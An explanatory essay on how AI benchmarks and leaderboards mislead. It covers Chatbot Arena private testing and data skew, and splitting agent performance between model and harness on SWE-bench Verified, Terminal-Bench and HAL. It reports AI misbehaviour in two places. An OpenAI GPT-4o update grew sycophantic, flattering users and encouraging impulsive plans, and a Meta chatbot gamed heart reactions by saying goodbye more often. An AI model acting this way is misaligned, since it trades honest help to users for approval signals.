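On the website Chatbot Arena, users' reactions are the benchmark itself. A visitor enters a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site gave large developers two unfair advantages. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

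One advantage was private testing, which let developers see the scores of several variants before choosing which to make public. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Picking the highest of several noisy scores produces a gain even if all the variants are equally good. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest of 20 will be, on average, about 1.87σ above the mean. That is 19 points if σ is 10 and 56 points if σ is 30.

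Singh and colleagues' simulation is hard to use. Their text puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. On the usual Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes.

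The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model to the real site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that this difference is within the margins of error. But a developer who can keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise until enough new votes arrive.

New votes do not remove the advantage of choosing a variant that Arena voters really prefer. LMArena considers this kind of selection good because it helps developers find their best models. The blogger Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply skipped over the selection problem, which encourages developers to game the ranking and hides how their other variants did.

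The second advantage was data. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The prompts are useful for training partly because they recur. About 7% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, the next month.

To measure the value of this data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times with the same training budget, changing only the share of examples from the Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, using an AI judge to compare its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

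| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena fairly objected that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not the live leaderboard, so the doubled win rate doesn't show how far a model would rise there. The experiment does show that training on one group of users' requests can greatly improve results on similar requests without improving general knowledge as MMLU measures it.

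LMArena maintained that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference later in 2025 still reported 27 private variants.

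### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Votes and ratings can also reward a fault. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

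The tests before release, which covered mathematics, coding and general chat, had mostly looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own specification for its models had a whole section against it.

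OpenAI first changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), which quickly reduced much of the harm. It then restored the older weights over about a day. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good.

An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of user approval more cleanly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted "Love" reactions, hearts that users attach to about one message in a thousand. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the heaviest weighting raised the rate of Love reactions by 28%. That version's average score from a separate model trained to judge helpfulness fell by 16%.

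The chatbot had also begun to say goodbye too often, with the share of responses containing "bye" rising from 0.7% to 2.8%. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. A company that looked only at reactions would have ranked this version best of the three.

### Feedback that changes only the harness

A company can respond to the same signals without training the model. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how Cursor measures the share of the agent's code that remains in a user's codebase after fixed periods, which it calls the Keep Rate. A language model also reads the user's next message to judge whether they were satisfied. A user who moves on to another feature probably was, while one who pastes in an error report was not. Cursor uses these measures to compare versions of its harness in A/B tests. In one test, a more expensive model for summarising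 long histories made almost no difference, so Cursor dropped the idea.

The Keep Rate is similar to the first measure in the Composer 1.5 test, so if Cursor's product improves between two dates, outsiders can't tell from user data alone whether the company retrained the model or rewrote the software around it. The same behaviour can come from either layer. According to Jackson and colleagues, a programmer found in 2022 that GitHub's Copilot, a rival to Tab, used a small separate filter to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab's weights to withhold some suggestions.

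Changes to the harness can matter a great deal to users but hardly affect a benchmark score. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules and checks later work against them, without changing the model's weights. With GPT-5.6 Luna on a set of agent tasks, the share of responses that broke a user's stated preferences fell from 99.8% to 34.7%, while the task score went from 77.4 to 77.2. On 49 coding tasks, rules learned from earlier feedback raised the quality of first answers by less than 2 points for each of two models. Simulated users supplied the corrections in these tests, and real users may be less consistent.

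### The missing benchmark comparisons

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own work, counts an update as an improvement only if the new agent beats the old one under comparable conditions. Companies with many users rarely publish such comparisons on standard benchmarks.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared the seventh version of a chatbot for Meta's social apps with the Llama model the project started from. MMLU fell from 83.6% to 79.5%, and MATH, a test of competition mathematics, fell from 68.0% to 50.5%. But this version came before the public launch, and its training combined several methods and relied heavily on paid annotators. Meta released no such comparison for the eight later versions, which it developed using public traffic. The results show that tuning a model for conversation can lower its benchmark scores,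 but not how much of the drop came from users' feedback.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence. The study gave a small Gemma 4 model a long series of related tasks, with one rating and comment from a simulated user after each. Two methods stored lessons in the harness and two trained the weights. The study then tested the resulting systems on new tasks and on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

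| Method | What feedback changed | New research tasks | New office tasks | Mean of standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 21.3 | 40.2 | 52.9 |
| EvoSkill | Harness | 26.9 | 40.9 | 52.9 |
| CASCADE | Harness | 24.9 | 45.6 | 52.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | Weights | 37.0 | 44.5 | 53.0 |
| SRE, the researchers' own | Weights | 41.2 | 46.8 | 52.9 |

SRE has the model make seven extra attempts at each task after the user has moved on, and a frozen copy of the original model grades them using the user's comments. SRE nearly doubled the score on research tasks. On office tasks, storing past successes in the harness worked slightly better than the simpler training method, so neither the harness nor the model was always the better place to put the feedback. SRE's figure in the last column comes from the version trained on office tasks.

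The standard benchmarks ran without a harness, so stored lessons could not have affected them. Training could have affected them, but the mean score changed by less than 0.1 points. The change may be larger for a commercial model that learns from far more people over many months. To measure how real-time RL affects Composer's benchmark scores, Cursor would have to run an early and a late checkpoint in both the old and new harnesses.

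## Dividing the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard between model and harness

A model's effect is easiest to separate from its harness's when the same models run in several harnesses. Few developers publish such tests, but public leaderboards provide some of the same information because teams sometimes submit the same model in different harnesses. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) uses 166 submissions to SWE-bench Verified to estimate how much an agent's ability depends on the model, the harness and the particular pairing. In the small group of runs where models and harnesses properly overlap, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability. That figure has wide margins of error and depends heavily on which models are in the group.

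### The 166 runs

The maintainers of SWE-bench Verified publish whether each submission passed or failed each of the benchmark's 500 bug-fixing tasks. The data cover 166 submissions from October 2023 to September 2026. The weakest solved 0.4% of the tasks and the strongest 79.2%. Every submission failed the same 27 tasks.

Submitters name their model and harness in a file, but not in a standard form. Bulut had to work out, for example, that "claude-4-sonnet" and "claude-sonnet-4" were the same model. Bulut ignored version numbers in harness names, so early and late releases of a harness count as the same harness. Submitters did not disclose the model in 34 runs, and each of these runs counts as a separate model. The cleaned data contain 111 models and 65 harnesses.

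Bulut excluded two further runs because their files contradicted their reported scores. One of them, with Gemini 3 Pro, was reported at 69.6%, but its file marked every task as failed. Including the two runs would have made the estimated effect of particular pairings more than five times as large. Only 41 runs had a reported score that Bulut could check this way, so similar errors may remain in the others.

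### Building the equation

A student's exam mark depends on the student and on how hard the questions were. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, separates the two by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Bulut treats runs as the students and coding tasks as the questions.

The calculation uses log-odds instead of percentages. If p is the chance of success, then

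log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 90% chance has log-odds of about 2.2, and a 10% chance has log-odds of about −2.2. The simplest item response model, called the Rasch model, is

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty.

A run with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of solving a task with a difficulty of 1 and a 12% chance of solving one with a difficulty of 3.

Bulut then divides a run's ability into the effect of the model and the effect of the harness. If the model's effect and the task's difficulty are both 1, the chance of success is again 50%. Adding a harness effect of 0.5 raises the log-odds from 0 to 0.5 and the chance of success to about 62%.

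The third part belongs to the pair. A harness may have prompts written for another company's model, so that this model does worse in it than the two separate effects would predict. If the pair's effect is −0.3, the log-odds fall to 0.2 and the chance to 55%. The full equation is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = μ + γ + δ − b,

where μ is the model's effect, γ the harness's, δ the pair's, and b the difficulty of the task.

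On this scale, the same harness adds fewer percentage points when a task is very easy or very hard for the model. A harness worth 0.5 raises the chance of success from 50% to about 62%, a gain of 12 points, but only from 90% to about 94% or from 10% to about 15%. Adding 12 points in every case would raise the 90% chance to 102%, which is impossible.

The harness's effect on a benchmark score also depends on the mix of tasks. If a model has a 50% chance on every task, the harness lifts its score from 50% to 62%. If the model instead has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, its score also starts at 50%, but the harness lifts it only to about 55%.

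To compare the three parts, Bulut assumes that each kind of effect follows a normal distribution around zero, and estimates how widely each one spreads. The model's share is

model variance / (model variance + harness variance + pair variance).

For all 166 runs, the estimated variances are 1.66 for models, 1.19 for harnesses and 0.29 for model-harness pairs, or 53%, 38% and 9% of their total. This total excludes differences between tasks.

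### Models that appear in only one harness

The 38% for harnesses is hard to trust because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness and 39 of the 65 harnesses ran with only one model. Suppose a company submits its own model in its own harness, neither appears in any other run, and the run's ability is 2 units above average. We can tell from the data that the model and harness effects add up to 2, but not how much each contributes.

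The software still produces an answer, based on its assumptions about how much each kind of effect varies. With the variances above, it would assign roughly 1.06 to the model, 0.76 to the harness and 0.18 to the pair. These are the overall shares of 53%, 38% and 9% applied to a single run, so the run adds almost no information about the split beyond what was in the other data.

Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the runs that overlap, after repeatedly removing every run whose model appears in only one harness or whose harness appears with only one model, until no such runs were left. Only 35 of the 166 runs remained, with 10 models and 10 harnesses. In this group, the model's share is 81%, the harness's 14% and the pair's 5%.

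With so few runs, the 95% intervals are very wide, at 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the harness and 2% to 14% for the pair. The harness interval just includes the 38% from the full set, so the smaller group does not rule out that figure.

Bulut also tested whether each term improves the equation's fit. Removing the model term or the pair term made the fit clearly worse. Removing the harness term did not (p = 0.11), although this kind of test tends to miss small effects. The overlapping runs therefore show that particular combinations do better or worse than expected from the model and harness separately, but they don't establish that some harnesses are better than others for models in general.

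### Why the shares depend on the models

The harness's share fell from 38% to 14%, but the estimated variance between harnesses fell much less, from 1.19 to 0.85. Most of the drop in share came from the variance between models, which tripled from 1.66 to 5.11. The ten models in the overlapping runs differ from one another far more than the models in the full set do, which lowers the share of everything else.

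If the ten models had performed similarly, with a variance of only 0.25, and the harness and pair variances had stayed the same, the model's share would have been 18% and the harness's 60%. A buyer choosing between a few leading models is closer to this situation than to a comparison that includes models from 2023.

The harness effects are also fairly large in absolute terms. Their variance of 0.85 means a standard deviation of 0.92, and a harness one standard deviation better than average would raise a 50% chance of success to about 72%. An evaluator who saw only the 14% might wrongly conclude that the choice of harness hardly matters.

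### The same analysis on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has better data for this purpose. It consists of 89 command-line tasks, from compiling software to breaking codes, and entries on its leaderboard are meant to include five attempts at each one. Of the 55 models on the leaderboard, 29 appear in more than one harness. The benchmark's developers also ran many of the models in the standard Terminus 2 harness. Bulut analysed 143 runs, with 62,682 attempts in total.

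| Runs | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 109 with one disclosed model | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 that overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 that overlap | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The intervals for the full Terminal-Bench set are much narrower, at 82% to 93% for the model, 4% to 14% for the harness and 2% to 6% for the pair. The harness term is statistically significant here, and its standard deviation is about 0.47, close to the 0.5 in the worked example.

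Terminus 2 also provides a check on the model effects. Bulut estimated each model's effect using only runs from the other harnesses, then compared it with the model's ability in Terminus 2. The correlation across 25 models was 0.95. This is good evidence that the model effects reflect something about the models that persists across harnesses, at least when the models differ as much as these do.

The two leaderboards cannot show how scores would change if someone replaced only the harness. Teams choose their models and harnesses together, and a team with a strong model may also have more engineers and a larger budget. The effect that the equation assigns to the harness or the model may include some of the effect of those extra resources.

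### Predicting a pair that nobody has run

A useful equation should predict how a known model will score in a known harness, even if the two have never run together. To test this, Bulut divided the SWE-bench Verified runs into five groups, fitted the equation to four and predicted the fifth, repeating this for each group. For the 36 runs whose model and harness had both appeared in the other groups, but never together, the predictions were off by an average of 7.4 percentage points.

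A much simpler method, which ignores the harness and uses the average score of the model's other runs, did just as well, with an error of 7.2 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the equation did slightly better than this method, with an error of 4.1 points against 4.9. The harness estimates therefore helped a little on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models and harnesses overlapped well, but didn't help on SWE-bench Verified, where they rarely overlapped.

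Adding effects in percentage points instead of log-odds worked badly. On the same 36 SWE-bench runs, that method was off by 13.7 points.

The equation also understates the uncertainty in its predictions for repeated submissions. When the same pair already appeared in the data, the prediction was off by only 4.6 points, but the 95% intervals contained the true ability just 58% of the time. Two runs with the same labels can differ by more than these intervals allow, partly through luck and partly because of new harness versions or larger budgets that the labels don't record. The pair term absorbs all of this variation, so its 5% doesn't measure only how well particular models and harnesses suit each other.

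### Whether the effects simply add up

Two earlier studies of the same leaderboard seem to disagree about the pair term. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out and treats an agent's ability as the sum of the model's effect and the harness's effect. This made it possible to combine four coding benchmarks that share few complete agents but do share models and harnesses.

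Ge and colleagues judged the equation by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. On SWE-bench Verified, the equation scored 0.930 for pairs left out of the fitting. Predicting from each task's average success rate alone scored 0.852, and an equation fitted to all the data, including the held-out results, scored 0.949. In a related test, giving every agent a separate ability improved the AUC by only 0.001. They concluded that the model and harness effects add up without an extra term for the pair.

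AUC is a weak test of that conclusion, because a predictor can score well using task difficulty alone. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum of the model and harness effects with whichever was larger, which makes little sense as a theory of agents, the AUC fell only from 0.939 to 0.937. In their combined data, 46 of the 72 harnesses appeared only once, so most harnesses had no second model for checking the sum.

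*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares results for the same model in different harnesses. Among 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet's range across eight harnesses was 19.8 points. The thirty best submissions are all within 8.8 points of one another.

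Liu and colleagues then found nine cases in which two models had both run in the same two harnesses, and tested whether the gap between the harnesses was the same for both models. The gap differed significantly in six cases, after a correction for the number of tests. In two of those six, the better harness for one model was the worse one for the other. Bulut's data show the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in an agent from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o scored only 26% in that agent, but 38% to 39% in two other harnesses, Agentless and AutoCodeRover.

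Some of the six differences may come from the choice of scale. EPAM's harness beat the SWE-agent harness by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The gap could shrink like this even if neither harness particularly suited either model, because, as the worked example shows, a harness with a constant effect in log-odds adds fewer percentage points when a model already solves most tasks. The choice of scale cannot explain a reversal in which harness is better, because a harness that is better in percentage points is also better in log-odds.

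The size of the reversals is less certain. EPAM submitted its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and it solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. That range of 116 tasks is larger than either reversal, which are about 76 and 83 tasks. Liu and colleagues averaged the three submissions, and their test accounts for the choice of tasks but not changes between submissions. When they used only the best submission for each pair, five of the nine differences were still significant.

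They also report that a purely additive equation, in percentage points, accounts for 98.9% of the variance in scores among 20 model-harness pairs. This is weak support for Ge and colleagues, because an equation with 10 harnesses and 7 models has 16 adjustable numbers and would almost certainly come close to fitting only 20 scores.

Bulut's results suggest that both studies are partly right. Model and harness effects are not strictly additive on either leaderboard, as Liu and colleagues found, but the departures are small enough for addition to be a useful approximation. When two models had run in the same two harnesses, the same model scored higher in both in 13 of 15 comparisons, and the two exceptions were between models with similar scores. A leaderboard can therefore be a reasonable guide to which of two models is stronger when their scores are far apart, but still a poor way to choose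 a harness for a particular model.

Ge and colleagues warn that their result may stop holding as developers train more models alongside specialised harnesses, as Cursor did with Composer 2. Harness effects are already larger in some controlled tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, for example, reports that switching among four customer-service harnesses changed one model's reward by up to 0.267 and altered the ranking of models.

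### Including the tasks in the total

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) attributes a much smaller share to the model. It analyses 29,923 attempts, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses, on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project. The benchmarks range from web browsing to reproducing scientific results.

| Source of variance | Share of total |
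|---|---|
| Difficulty of individual tasks | 32.8% |
| Differences between benchmarks | 25.8% |
| Unexplained | 23.7% |
| Harnesses suiting particular tasks | 5.2% |
| Model | 3.3% |
| Harness | 2.0% |
| Pair of model and harness | 0.8% |

The remaining 6% or so comes from other combinations, such as models that do unusually well on one benchmark.

The 3.3% and Bulut's 81% are compatible because they have different denominators. Bulut divides up only the differences in ability between agents, while Hardy and colleagues divide up everything that affects whether an attempt succeeds. If the last three rows of the table made up the total, the model would account for 54%, the harness 33% and the pair 13%. These shares are close to Bulut's for all 166 runs, though this may be a coincidence. Most of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so the harness figure is uncertain here too.

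Hardy and colleagues are mainly interested in reliability, meaning how well a ranking would hold up under different tasks and harnesses. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, they calculate it as

reliability = M / (M + T/t + P/h + E/(t × h)).

M is the variance between models, T the variance from some models suiting particular tasks better than others do, P the variance from particular pairings of model and harness, and E the unexplained variance. The test uses t tasks and h harnesses. A value of 1 means the ranking would be the same under any similar conditions.

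They applied this to SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task sample of the benchmark that they tested with two harnesses. The reliability was 0.993 for ranking complete agents but only 0.543 for ranking the models inside them. Even unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability for ranking models only to 0.552, because the terms with T and E shrink towards zero as t grows, but P/h stays the same. By the same formula, using six harnesses instead of two would raise that ceiling to roughly 0.79.

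The 0.543 is a shaky estimate. The data for this benchmark contain 24 models but only 26 model-harness pairs, so at most two models ran in both harnesses. The value also depends on which models are ranked, since M is small when they are all about equally good. A test that reliably separates a 2023 model from a 2026 one may therefore be unable to rank this year's leading models.

### Faults in the benchmark

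The best agents on SWE-bench Verified now solve mostly the same tasks. Liu and colleagues found that the ten highest-scoring submissions all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differ on only 164. They also compared neighboring submissions in the top thirty using McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. None of the 29 comparisons showed a significant difference. On the original SWE-bench test set, which is much larger and where agents' abilities vary more, 14 of 23 such comparisons did.

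Some of the tasks are also faulty. OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified to remove bad tasks, stopped using it in February 2026. The company had audited 138 problems that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently. According to the website Useful Machines, it found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected repairs that worked. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered only problems that o3 had struggled with, but the roughly 82 faulty tasks it found make up 16% of the benchmark.

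The top agents mostly fail on tasks that people also considered hard, so faulty tasks probably do not explain most of the shared failures. Before any of these agents existed, human annotators estimated how long each repair would take. They expected more than an hour for 33% of the 51 tasks that none of the top ten agents solved, and less than 15 minutes for 49% of the 285 tasks that all ten solved.

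Tests can be too lenient as well. *UTBoost (2025)* reports that stricter tests on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of tasks, lowered the leading agent's score from 48.33% to 46.33%. An IBM agent's score fell from 23.67% to 22.33%, which put it behind an agent it had previously beaten.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination, the leaking of test answers into training data. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated". The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that OpenAI found models from three companies, including its own GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, could reproduce some of the human repairs from memory. The article adds that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring a test on which contamination can inflate its rivals' scores.

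Independent evidence supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models, given only the text of a bug report, correctly named the file containing the bug 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified but only 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the top agents did better on older tasks, which have had more time to enter training data. They found no detectable effect, though a task's age is only a rough guide to whether a model has seen it.

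Contamination may also account for some of the 81% in Bulut's split, because some models may have seen more of the answers than others. A model that remembers a repair can use it in almost any harness, so the equation counts the memory as part of the model's effect. The pass-or-fail results alone cannot show how much of the 81% comes from contamination.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

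## The same model in different harnesses

On a public leaderboard, a high score in a particular harness may partly reflect a strong team. An evaluator can avoid this problem with a harness swap, which means running one model on the same tasks in two or more harnesses and comparing the scores. Such experiments have found gaps of zero to 39 points. Some researchers conclude that the harness matters at least as much as the model, while others conclude that it mostly affects cost.

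### Swaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is useful for comparing the same model in different harnesses because it publishes cost as well as accuracy. On most benchmarks, HAL runs models both in a general-purpose harness and in one made for that benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes its software, which runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines under common conditions. The paper's analysis covered 21,730 attempts by 9 models on 9 benchmarks and cost about $40,000.

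*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses HAL's results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, customer service and scientific work. The baseline is HAL's general-purpose harness, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. For example, the model searches the web by writing and running a program.

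For each model that ran in both harnesses, Gundlach and colleagues drew an arrow from its cost and accuracy in the general harness to its cost and accuracy in the specialist one. They measured accuracy in log-odds, as Bulut did.

On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis for scientific research, the specialist harness consistently made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and file reading, some models became cheaper and more accurate in the specialist harness, while others lost accuracy, cost more, or both. The model rankings also differed considerably between the two GAIA harnesses. Kendall's tau was only 0.17, which means a randomly chosen pair of models had about a 58% chance of keeping the same order. Across all the benchmarks, uniform and mixed effects were about equally common.

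In the strongest cases, a specialist harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so they equate switching to such a harness with roughly two years of progress. However, this compares the best switches with an average rate of progress, and some other specialist harnesses gained accuracy only by using many more tokens.

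### What the regression holds fixed

To compare models and harnesses as explanations, Gundlach and colleagues began with an equation that contains neither:

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = benchmark effect + β × ln(cost).

They judged its fit by the adjusted R², the share of variance an equation explains after a penalty for each variable it uses:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1),

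where n is the number of results and p the number of variables. The starting equation scored 0.519. They then fitted it again with a separate effect for each model, and again with a separate effect for each harness instead. The harness effects improved the fit more. Adding both sets one after the other led to a similar conclusion in either order.

The result applies only to performance at a given cost. Expensive models tend to be better, so the cost term can absorb part of a strong model's advantage. The comparison also fits harnesses more flexibly than models, because most specialist harnesses appear on only one benchmark and each gets an effect fitted to that benchmark alone. Each model gets a single effect across all benchmarks, even if it is good at coding and poor at web browsing.

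Hardy and colleagues analysed HAL's data without holding cost fixed and could not tell whether models or harnesses varied more, putting the probability at about 50% for each. But they found an 84% probability that changing the harness affects which tasks get solved more than changing the model does. A harness can therefore help on some tasks and hurt on others without much effect on the total score.

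Gundlach and colleagues call their work a first pass and had Claude Opus carry out the data analysis under their guidance. They warn that every gain is relative to HAL's general harness, and that the specialist harnesses would look far better compared with a baseline without tools. A specialist harness may also fit its benchmark too closely to work well elsewhere. The data don't show which part of a harness helps, or whether harnesses have improved over time.

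One of the best results came from Claude models in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the findings of scientific papers. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may train Claude to work well in that harness, much as Cursor trained Composer 2 inside its own product, but they acknowledge their data can't establish this.

### Similar scores with very different token use

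In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. They kept the instructions, tests and 15-minute time limit the same and used nearly identical system prompts, but each harness kept its own tools and way of managing history.

To measure efficiency, they divided all the tokens a model used, including those spent on failed tasks, by the number of tasks it solved.

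| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: pass rate | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: pass rate | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

For the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The number of turns was similar, so most of the difference came from the amount of text in each turn or from how the harnesses count tokens. With only 50 tasks, even the 8-point gap is barely distinguishable from chance. The study's breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer successes for four of the six combinations, which would widen the largest gap to 10 points.

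Using 40 times as many tokens doesn't necessarily cost 40 times as much. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, and companies charge less for text that their servers have already stored. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that one company charges 29% of the normal input price for such text and another only 3%. In the paper's experiments, the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with one model, but less than 10% more with another.

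Liu and Han also ran the same model in the same harness again, a control that most harness comparisons lack. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on 445 easier tasks.

On the hard tasks, two runs of an unchanged agent typically differed in 13% of their outcomes. Changing the harness also changed 13% of outcomes, while changing the model changed 26%. Averaged over the seven models, no harness was clearly better than another.

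Some pairs did differ. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses on the larger set, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Hitting the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

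At the level of noise seen in the reruns, a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. This is a reason for caution about the large harness effect that *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports, because the change of 0.267 in one model's reward amounts to 4 tasks out of 15.

### Experiments with larger gaps

In other experiments, the harness changed scores much more. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered the hypotheses in advance and tested five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each question. The first harness, ReAct, was a simple loop in which the model acted, read the result and acted again. In the second, the model made a plan before acting. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, all the same model.

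On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst, excluding attempts that a software fault interrupted. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, because the fault mainly affected the two more elaborate harnesses. ReAct also had a different set of web tools, so the gap can't be credited entirely to planning and review.

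*DeltaScience* (2026) gave agents 65 private scientific tasks, such as reconstructing the edge of a plasma in a fusion reactor, with five attempts at each. Tencent's HY4 model averaged 38.3 in a harness called DSH and 27.3 in CodeBuddy, a difference of 11.0 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.4). Replacing HY4 with a different model changed the score by 5.1 points in CodeBuddy and 6.0 in DSH.

The result is good evidence that HY4 works better in DSH than in CodeBuddy on these tasks. Attempts in CodeBuddy hit the time limit more often, but the gap is still 8.6 points when timed-out attempts are excluded. About 2 points of the 11-point gap come from chemical synthesis planning tasks, on which HY4 scored zero in CodeBuddy. The study can't show that harnesses matter more than models in general, because it swapped the harness for only one model. One of the two model swaps was also between HY4 and its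 Flash version, so a small difference there is unsurprising.

Epoch AI reports that changing the harness shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. According to its newsletter, the harness affects overall performance more than any other choice in setting up an agent benchmark, especially for weaker models.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, provide some support for the idea that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness. They ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. Models with higher average scores generally varied less between harnesses, even with Qwen left out. Starace predicted the same pattern but didn't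 find it. Among the Claude models, the strongest gained the most from the elaborate harnesses on the harder questions.

### Every model in every harness

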